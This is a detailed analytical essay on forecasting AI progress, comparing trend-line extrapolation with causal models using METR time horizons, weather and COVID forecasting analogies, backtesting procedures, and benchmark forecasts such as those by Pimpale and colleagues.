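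Modellers answer that a forecaster who relies on judgement also makes such guesses, but nobody can see them. The AI Futures Project put the assumptions of its earlier model in writing, so other people could check them. With median parameters, that model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stricter milestone, in January 2027, and the project's new model predicts December 2031. The modellers attribute about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone. While revising this part, they found that they had implicitly assumed in the old model that software progress never gets harder, and that the model had a bug in how AI's help grew over time. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from new parameter values, slower projected growth of compute and staff, and counting experiment compute as an input.

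The same episode shows how unstable such forecasts are. The modellers say that changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence did. Both also adjust the result by hand, partly to account for mistakes they haven't found yet. Lifland moves his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and Kokotajlo his from 2029 to 2030.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's note asks how much of this machinery is necessary. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and his has 8. He drops the time horizon and research taste, and keeps Jones's equation with a simpler formula for research effort:

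$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{\zeta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log E - \log E_{1/2})\big)$$

$L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the remaining $1-f$, so at $f = 0.5$ they have twice as much labour for each task, and at $f = 0.99$ they have a hundred times as much. The exponent $a$ reduces the benefit. With $a = 0.2$, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only 2.5. The second formula is an S-curve in effective compute $E$, where $E_{1/2}$ is the level at which AI can do half the work and $v$ is how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

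Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, though he spent only about 15 hours on his version and calls its parameter values educated guesses. The two models also share much of their structure, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

A still simpler calculation gives almost the same date. Kwa assumes that algorithms become 5 times as efficient each year and that compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If AI could do 37.5% of the work in January 2026 and $v$ has a middle value, constant growth at that pace reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031. This calculation leaves out the research feedback and the later slowdown in compute that Kwa assumes, but the two roughly cancel. For predicting the date alone, the causal model is therefore little better than a straight line in $\log E$.

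### Weather and epidemics

Weather forecasting is the standard example of a causal model that beats naive baselines. Physicists know the equations for air, heat and moisture, and weather services measure the state of the atmosphere every day. *WeatherBench* (2020), a set of data and tests for weather models, gives the typical errors of several methods. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the errors three and five days ahead. Geopotential at 500 hPa describes the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up.

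| Forecast | Geopotential (m²/s²) | Temperature near the ground (°C) | Precipitation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 936 / 1033 | 3.00 / 3.27 | 3.23 / 3.24 |
| Average for the time of year | 816 | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Physics model, coarse version | 489 / 743 | 3.21 / 3.69 | not given |
| Physics model, operational version | 154 / 334 | 1.35 / 1.77 | 2.36 / 2.59 |

The operational weather model's error in forecasting the pressure pattern three days ahead is a sixth of the no-change forecast's. But the coarse version, which uses the same physics with less detail, is worse than a no-change forecast at predicting temperature near the ground. For precipitation, even the operational model is slightly worse than the seasonal average, on a measure that heavily penalises rain in the wrong place. Knowing the mechanism is enough to beat a simple forecast only if the model represents it in sufficient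 detail for the quantity being predicted.

Physics models no longer clearly lead in weather forecasting, either. AI weather models, which learn patterns from past data, now often have smaller errors overall. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models also beat Europe's leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time considered. This is still disputed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and others that found physics models better at record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Wessel and colleagues attribute such results to comparing single-valued forecasts instead of full probabilities. Weather records are long enough for a flexible model to learn from, but METR's series contains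 only a few dozen AI systems, so forecasters of AI progress can't replace theory with data in the same way.

Epidemics are a harder case, because people change their behaviour. Astral Codex Ten uses them as an example of a process forecasters can understand, since someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible can predict when the curve will flatten. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams tried to predict this for the United States, and a shared archive called the Forecast Hub collected their forecasts every week.

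*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths from 28 of the models, covering 55 locations over 79 weeks. Many models failed to beat a naive baseline. An ensemble that combined the forecasts from all eligible models beat the baseline and was more accurate than every model in it.

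Differing assumptions about policy and behaviour complicate this comparison between causal models and trends. Some teams modelled the effects of policy on behaviour, and others assumed that current trends would continue. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change. Cramer and colleagues note that the Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most models in practice depended on assumptions about future policy and behaviour. A model could therefore describe transmission correctly and still get the number of deaths wrong, just as a model of AI progress can have the right equation but assume the wrong path for compute.

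The successes in both fields had a reasonably well-known mechanism, regular measurements of the inputs, and frequent scoring. Scoring shows modellers which errors to fix. By May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and outcomes arrived every week.

### When compute stops growing

Modellers of AI progress have much less to work with. More compute has improved AI systems fairly regularly over many orders of magnitude, but nobody fully understands why or knows whether this will continue. The inputs are also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues had to reconstruct OpenAI's compute from tax filings and outside estimates of its spending, and partly guess which chips it used and how heavily. Modellers also lack frequent scoring of their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks both resolved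 forecasts for calibration and independent validation of its influential models. Kwa would like to backtest his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this probably isn't feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

The modellers concede most of this. The AI Futures Project says nobody should trust its model, or any other, completely, but it defends modelling because the questions still need answers. A government considering a cap on compute needs to know what would happen under the cap, which a trend line can't show. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters organise their work around conditional questions of this kind, because a probability alone doesn't show a decision-maker what an action would change. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool where users can enter any path for compute and get the matching path for the time horizon.

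This defence is right that a causal model is needed, but the existing models disagree about what happens if compute stops growing. The figures in the first and third rows below are calculated from the published estimates.

| Model | What improves the algorithms | Progress when compute is flat |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' compute equation | nothing specified; they improve with time | continues at about 50% to 70% of the old pace |
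| Whitfill and colleagues, main version | experiment compute | growth of the horizon fades towards zero |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with researchers | experiment compute and human labour | growth slows to one doubling about every five years |
| AI Futures Model, after AI has fully automated AI research | compute, labour and research taste | better research taste alone makes progress speed up in 38% of simulations |

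The range runs from near-standstill to acceleration, and the period that the models cover contains no halt in compute to check it against.

In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's post, one commenter argued that extrapolating the trend over time should work better than a causal model unless investment stops or AI greatly speeds up research. Another asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't also alter the trend if a massive one would. The suggested answer was that many effects push in opposite directions and usually cancel. The evidence was a quick comparison for semiconductors, in which time fitted progress slightly better than cumulative investment did. But the comparison covers only one technology, and investment grew along with time for most of the period, as inputs did in the studies of production and cost.

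Better measurements would help more than extra equations. Kwa and Kokotajlo would both prefer to build on coding uplift, which is how much more work programmers get done with AI than without it. Uplift is closer than the time horizon to what drives research feedback, and researchers can measure it in controlled trials. Kokotajlo would extrapolate it directly if someone had run a good study every six months for the past few years, but nobody has.

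## The view that the record cannot yet rank them, and what a fair test requires

The record of AI forecasts may be too limited to show whether trend lines or causal models forecast better. There are few frontier systems to forecast, their results aren't independent, the measurements keep changing, and curves that give different forecasts fit past data about equally well. METR's time horizons have all four problems, and METR describes most of them in its notes.

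### Few systems, tested on the same tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. Eleven of the 14 had been state of the art. METR also doesn't test every new system. In mid-2026, it still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Whether a forecast of the longest measured horizon comes true therefore depends partly on which systems METR has had time to test.

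Eleven systems also provide less evidence than eleven independent results would. Developers build new systems on their old ones, so whatever made Claude Opus 4.5 better than expected probably helped Claude Opus 4.6 too. And because all systems attempt the same tasks, one odd task can distort several horizons at once. If every pair of $n$ results has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

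$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Nobody knows the correlation here, but if it were 0.5, eleven systems would count for 1.8 independent ones, and no number of systems would count for more than two.

### Measurements that keep changing

For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest systems. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for systems released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

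Some individual horizons changed much more. The horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Measured progress between the two systems therefore grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither system had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecast of 5 doublings would have been too high on the old tasks and too low on the new ones.

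In March 2026, METR also corrected its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep success curves and so made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). For a strong system, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about 0.3 of a doubling, and changed those of earlier systems less.

The fit can still give odd results. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered system was strictly better. The real system's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon.

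The human timings are another source of error. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacks valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. People were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's analysis suggests that four out of five estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, so the horizons of the best systems are probably too long. One attempt to correct for this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

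Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers make the measure nearly worthless as a guide to whether AI will replace workers. This objection matters less when comparing forecasts, because an error that scales all horizons equally doesn't change the number of doublings between two systems. But a bias that grows with task length would change that number, and METR had to estimate how long most of the long tasks take people.

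### The ceiling

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the system solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and in its February progress report METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. METR issued its warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added Anthropic's next system, Claude Mythos Preview.

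A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how much this matters. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits her prediction, made on 14 January 2026, of the longest horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th percentile about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

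The middle 60% of Cotra's forecast spans 1.4 doublings. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or roughly 1.6 for the middle 60%. So METR's estimate of how capable the best system was in February was slightly more uncertain than Cotra's forecast of how capable the best one would be in December.

The ceiling also hides the most informative outcomes, because causal models with strong research feedback differ from straight-line extrapolations mainly at horizons above it. If METR can establish only that a horizon exceeds 16 hours, forecasts of 20 hours and 200 hours both count as correct.

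METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds harder tasks. In one open-ended task, according to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Harder tasks are necessary, but they change the test again. To keep the series comparable, METR would have to run the old systems on the new tasks, and developers have already withdrawn some of them.

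### Curves that the data can't separate

A straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off all fit METR's revised data about equally well. All four have a Brier score of 0.067, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result. But the levelling-off curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do.

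METR has tested some of its modelling choices by leaving one family of similar tasks out of the fit at a time and predicting each system's results on that family. The most accurate version gave all systems the same steepness $\beta$ instead of estimating one for each. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared steepness did better on 11. They then improved on that model by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time, along the same curve for every system. METR had tried something similar with a separate curve for each system, but it did not help.

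This shows that extra parameters can improve predictions when they are estimated from all the systems' data. But both tests involved predicting how a system already in the data would do on tasks it had not been scored on. Neither involved predicting later systems, so the results don't show which curve will predict the next one.

### How to run a fair test

A test of forecasts must also exclude information from after the forecast date. The procedure below works for both trend lines and causal models.

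1. Fix the target and the date. "The longest 50% horizon that METR has published by 31 December 2027" is a target, provided that the test also names the task suite and sets a rule for revisions and for values above the ceiling.
2. Use only data that were public on the forecast date, in the version that was public then.
3. Move the forecast date forward, add the data that have arrived since, and refit. Decide in advance how to choose the curve and the first year of data, and keep to that rule.
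4. Forecast the inputs too. If the test gives the model the true path of compute, call the result conditional.
5. Make no-change, drift and trend forecasts from the same data.
6. Measure errors in logarithms.
7. Score the range that each model gave, as well as its central forecast.
8. Check whether the difference in accuracy is larger than luck would produce.

Steps 2 and 3 guard against look-ahead, the use of later information in a backtest. That information can enter through revised data or, less obviously, through a curve or starting year that the tester picked because it turned out to work. Live forecasts avoid the problem because they are made before anyone knows the outcome.

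For step 4, it helps to run a causal model twice, once with forecast inputs and once with the actual ones. Only the first run is comparable with a trend line. If the error disappears in the second run, the equation was sound and the forecaster misjudged compute. If it remains, the equation or its coefficients are wrong.

Logarithms treat being too high by a factor of two and being too low by a factor of two as equally bad. They also stop the latest systems from dominating the result. In minutes, a 10% error on a 12-hour horizon is larger than the entire horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With base-2 logarithms, the error comes out in doublings:

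$$e = \log_2 \frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}}$$

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. METR estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for the first and 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes) for the second. A forecast of no change would therefore have been too low by 3.58 doublings.

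With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast is

$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes}$$

which misses by 1.91 doublings. This is a drift forecast with a slope borrowed from a fitted line. A pure drift forecast gives almost the same answer, since going from GPT-2's two seconds in early 2019 to 60 minutes took 10.8 doublings, at about 200 days each.

Forecasters could also have extrapolated a faster trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 version of METR's time-horizon paper, gave a doubling time of about seven months but noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. The faster estimate was based on only about six systems. A four-month doubling time gives a forecast of 428 minutes and a miss of 0.75.

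| Doubling time | Public since | Forecast (minutes) | Miss (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no change) | – | 60 | 3.58 too low |
| 7 months | March 2025 | 185 | 1.96 too low |
| 207 days | later version of the paper | 191 | 1.91 too low |
| 4 months, middle of the faster range | March 2025 | 428 | 0.75 too low |
| 109 days, systems since 2024, old tasks | January 2026 | 543 | 0.41 too low |
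| 89 days, systems since 2024, revised tasks | January 2026 | 899 | 0.32 too high |

A forecaster in early 2025 could not have used the doubling times in the last two rows, because METR calculated them from systems released during 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5.

The 207-day doubling time also uses information from after the forecast date, because it comes from a version of the paper that includes o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. This barely changes the forecast, since the seven-month doubling time published in March gives nearly the same result. The starting value matters more. METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes, and the 60-minute figure comes from the revised tasks of January 2026. With a starting value of 50 minutes and a seven-month doubling time, the forecast is 154 minutes, and the error increases to 2.2 doublings.

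Even that is not quite a forecast from 24 February, because METR did not publish its paper until 19 March, and nobody outside METR had the horizon or the trend on the day of the release. The starting value of 60 minutes also predates the March 2026 correction, while the outcome of 11 hours 59 minutes includes it. This probably matters little here, since the correction changed the estimates for earlier systems less than those for recent ones. But using the uncorrected value for Claude Opus 4.6 would have made every forecast that was too low look worse.

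Choosing between the two lines published in March 2025 is harder. Both were public, so a forecaster could have used either without look-ahead, but preferring the faster one because of what happened later is look-ahead. Kwa and colleagues made the slower line their main forecast and expressed low confidence in the faster one. A forecaster who had weighted them equally on the logarithmic scale would have predicted 281 minutes and missed by 1.35. Anyone who now says that extrapolation worked, or that it failed, has to name the line and say why a forecaster would have chosen it then. Modellers who can adjust their parameters afterwards usually have even more freedom to fit the outcome.

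The outcome is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon falls by 40% if METR leaves out its public tasks, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks that the system did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Still, private tasks alone would have been a reasonable basis for it. The next table gives the misses for four estimates of the system's horizon. It keeps the start at 60 minutes because METR found that these choices usually change the estimates for earlier systems much less.

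| How METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Miss at 207 days | Miss at 4 months | Miss at 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 1.91 too low | 0.75 too low | 0.22 too high |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 1.17 too low | 0.01 too low | 0.96 too high |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1.26 too low | 0.10 too low | 0.87 too high |
| Private tasks only, adjusted | 5 h 20 min | 0.74 too low | 0.42 too high | 1.39 too high |

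A four-month doubling time beats a 207-day one in every row. A three-month doubling time, also within the range suggested in March 2025, is the best forecast in the first row and the worst in the last. So METR's choice of tasks and corrections can reverse the ranking of the same two forecasts for the same AI system.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a sense of how large a miss of 1.91 doublings is. With shocks of half a doubling per quarter, as in the earlier example, and six years of past data, a drift forecast over 346 days has a standard deviation of 1.05 doublings. The 207-day forecast is then off by 1.8 standard deviations, which is unusual but not enough to rule it out. The no-change forecast is off by 3.7 standard deviations. If shocks are that size, this one comparison is strong evidence against no change, but it can't do much to distinguish between trend lines that differ by about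 one doubling.

Step 7 also matters here. Suppose two forecasters both predict 191 minutes, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and the other with 1.05. Their central forecasts are equally wrong, but the second forecaster gave the actual outcome more than 100 times the probability density, and so gets a higher log score, which is the logarithm of that density. If the outcome had been close to 191 minutes, the first would have scored higher.

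### How many wins are enough

A skill score expresses a model's error relative to a baseline's:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 207-day forecast scores 0.47 against a no-change baseline. The four-month forecast scores 0.79 against that baseline but only 0.61 against the 207-day forecast. A fair test should therefore compare a causal model with the strongest baseline available, because nearly any forecast beats no change when a series doubles several times a year.

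Three more frontier systems each add a comparison. The table uses METR's January 2026 values for the first three, counts days from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gives the forecast errors in doublings. All the forecasts were too low.

| System | Days | Horizon (minutes) | No change | 207 days | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 | 1.83 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
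| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 | 2.42 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 719 | 3.58 | 1.91 | 0.75 |
| Average | | | 2.21 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

The four-month line wins four times out of four. If the two lines were equally good and each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would still happen with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

or about 6%. It would take five wins out of five to get below the usual 5% threshold. Trying several models makes luck more likely still. If a modeller tests ten variants that are all no better than the baseline, and their results are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them wins all four comparisons.

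Counting wins ignores their size. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, uses it. For each outcome $i$, the tester takes the difference between the two models' losses, for example their absolute errors:

$$d_i = |e_{A,i}| - |e_{B,i}|$$

The test then asks whether the average difference is large compared with its own uncertainty:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / n}}$$

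Here $n$ is the number of outcomes and $\hat V$ estimates how much the differences vary, allowing for correlation between them. If the models are equally accurate, $DM$ should be near zero. In large samples, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be luck. In small samples the threshold is higher, about 3.2 for four independent differences.

Without the allowance for correlation, the four comparisons in the table give a value of 3.2, just past the threshold. This significant result in favor of the four-month line means almost nothing, because the outcomes show only that progress was faster than both forecasts. Since both were too low every time, the difference between their errors is the distance between the two lines, which grows in proportion to the number of days. Any two lines that start at 60 minutes and fall short of all four systems therefore give exactly the same 3.2.

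The allowance for correlation is meant to handle overlapping forecasts, but nobody can estimate correlations reliably from four numbers. It is better to forecast from several dates, over periods that don't overlap. Forecasts a year ahead then give one comparison a year. Forecasts a quarter ahead give four, but over one quarter the 207-day line and the four-month line differ by only 0.3 doublings. That is less than the assumed quarterly shock of 0.5, and much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

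More comparisons would help, but if one model's true win rate against the other were 70%, a tester who only counted wins would need nearly 40 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level. At one comparison a quarter, that would take almost ten years. Forecasting many benchmarks at once, as Govind Pimpale and others did in 2025, gives results sooner, but those comparisons aren't independent because the same new systems raise most benchmark scores together.

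## Whether knowing the inputs cuts the error on benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on dates. They backtested six methods of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction following. Three methods start from a model's training compute and three from its release date. The compute methods received the later models' true compute, just as Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models received the true future values of their inputs, so the backtest should show any benefit of knowing this input.

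### General ability as a middle step

Earlier researchers often predicted scores directly from compute. David Owen did this in 2024 for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict combined performance across many tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

In the same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto related compute to benchmark scores through a measure of general ability. They applied principal component analysis to models' scores on several benchmarks to find the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. This sum, called PC-1, accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

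A forecaster can't calculate PC-1 for a new family of models before running some of them on several benchmarks, so Pimpale and colleagues forecast PC-1 itself. As an alternative to PC-1, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

Their one-step methods fit an S-curve directly to the scores on one benchmark:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

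Here $y$ is the score and $x$ is either the release date or the logarithm of compute. The two-step methods follow the hidden-ability model, with a straight line from $x$ to the general measure $z$ and an S-curve from $z$ to the score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the line into the curve gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, which is again an S-curve in $x$. The two-step forecast therefore has the same shape as the one-step forecast and differs only in the data used to fit its coefficients. A one-step forecast for a mathematics benchmark is fitted to the few models that set records on it. In a two-step forecast, the line is fitted to the models with record values of PC-1 or Elo, and the S-curve is fitted to all the models, including the weak ones.

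Compute needed a correction first. Developers often train small models on more data than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Their raw compute therefore overstates how good they should be. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens (pieces of text), a standard formula gives the training loss, or prediction error:

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}}$$

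Training compute is about $6ND$. Pimpale and colleagues calculated each model's loss from this formula, then used the least compute needed to reach that loss.

### The date did at least as well as compute

They sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten, then predicted each group after the first using all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses get extra weight.

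| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted PC-1 from the date and then the benchmark score from PC-1, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Adding PC-1 cut the error of the date forecast by a third and that of the compute forecast by 12%. Compute was more accurate than the date by a negligible 0.6 percentage points when there was no middle step, and less accurate with either middle step.

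Compute contains information that the release date lacks. In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the later models, including weak ones, from one known quantity per model. The error was 0.068 with PC-1, 0.080 with Elo, 0.102 with compute and 0.146 with the release date. The date is a poor guide here because developers release small and large models in the same month. Forecasting the frontier mostly avoids this problem, since small models rarely set records. Compute therefore helps distinguish between models available at the same time, but it isn't necessarily better than the date for predicting the performance of the next record-setting model.

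A good fit also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. On the full data, the straight lines from compute and date to PC-1 and Elo all had an $R^2$ above 0.91, but forecasting benchmark scores from compute through Elo had twice the error of forecasting them from date through Elo.

The ranking rests on very few models. Only frontier models count towards the errors, and some of the groups span as little as two months. Pimpale and colleagues expect these errors to be noisy. The two columns may also score different models. A model is on the frontier in the date column if no earlier model scored higher, and in the compute column if no model with less compute scored higher. A small, efficient model released after a larger one that scored higher can therefore count only in the compute column.

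The six methods also don't include a no-change forecast, so even the best of them may not beat the simplest baseline. Over two months that baseline could be quite accurate. An S-curve with slope $\alpha$ is steepest at a score of 50%, where each point of capability adds $\alpha/4$ to the score. If capability rises by 15 ECI points a year, or 2.5 in two months, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI ($\alpha = 0.21$) would gain at most 13 percentage points, and one as shallow as WeirdML ($\alpha = 0.08$) at most 5. Those gains would be the no-change forecast's largest errors, so its typical error could easily be near the best method's 8 points.

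### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published live forecasts in February 2025, for three benchmarks that test AI agents:

- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real faults in Python software that the agent has to fix
- Cybench, 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions
- RE-Bench, seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, where 0 is the score of the code that the agent starts with and 1 is the level of human experts

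The forecast used release date to estimate Elo and Elo to estimate benchmark scores, although PC-1 had done better in the backtest. Nearly all frontier models have an Elo rating, but many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made one forecast for their own simple scaffold and another for the best agents on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they had only METR's runs, and METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the models.

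The outcomes in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also gives the best scores at the start of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, forecast | Best agents, forecast | Best score by January 2026 | No change | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 88% |
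| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 35% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | 0.61 | 1.1 |

The two-step method's forecasts for the best agents were closer than no-change forecasts on all three benchmarks, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was 6 points too high and no change would have been 9 points too low. On Cybench the forecast was 16 points too low, compared with 47 for no change, and on RE-Bench it was 0.40 too low, compared with 0.52. The method was also slightly closer than the survey median on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much further off on RE-Bench.

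Errors in percentage points don't show how far off these forecasts were in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, about two months after reaching 87%. Extended backwards, that curve reaches 80.9% in early autumn 2025, so progress was three or four months behind the forecast. The same calculation for Cybench gives 82% in about July 2026, roughly eight months after agents reached that score. For RE-Bench, using their assumed maximum score of 1.67, it gives 1.13 in mid-2027, about a year and a half after agents reached it.

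The Cybench miss depends heavily on one system. Anthropic reported an average success rate of 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 tasks, and 60% for its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Sonnet 4.5's score, the 66% forecast would have been 6 points too high.

The RE-Bench miss is partly due to a difference in testing. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company left out the two tasks that need internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five and counted the best attempt on four of them. The forecast was based on METR's less thorough runs on the full benchmark, so the true miss was probably smaller than 0.40. Gemini 3 Pro's result still fits Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for reaching expert level. But that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, around a central date of December 2026,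 which is too wide to test the forecast much.

The 54% and 55% forecasts for the simple scaffold can't be compared with these record scores. The scaffold has three tools and stops after 50 messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Grading the forecasts would require running the same scaffold with a newer model.

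### A benchmark with faulty questions

Later findings about SWE-bench Verified make its grade harder to interpret. OpenAI published the benchmark, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing it. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that solved every task correctly but failed wherever the tests were faulty would score at most about 84%.

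Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum score of 100%. With a maximum of 84%, their curve could have overshot the actual score by at most 3 points. Much of the overshoot may therefore come from faults in the benchmark rather than slower progress in AI.

The ceiling is in dispute. Epoch AI cites separate analyses that put the share of faulty tasks between 5% and 10%, and found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. Models may have passed some faulty tests by luck, or because they had seen the solutions. OpenAI also found that the benchmark's tasks and answers had increasingly entered the models' training data, which would raise scores without a gain in ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark as flawed.

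These two problems push the score in opposite directions by unknown amounts. So although the 87% prediction was 6 points higher than the published score, we can't tell how well it predicted the ability to fix software.

### Turning Mythos Preview's score into a time horizon

A general score can also predict a time horizon. Ho and colleagues' capability score did so with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, meaning its predictions were worse than using the average time horizon for every system. But Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to a random 60% of the systems and checked it on the rest, so they didn't test whether earlier systems predict later ones.

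Claude Mythos Preview provided a live test in 2026, because Anthropic published ECI scores for its own models before METR released a time horizon for the new system. Anthropic calculated the scores partly from internal benchmarks. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A later graph suggested 152 and 159.

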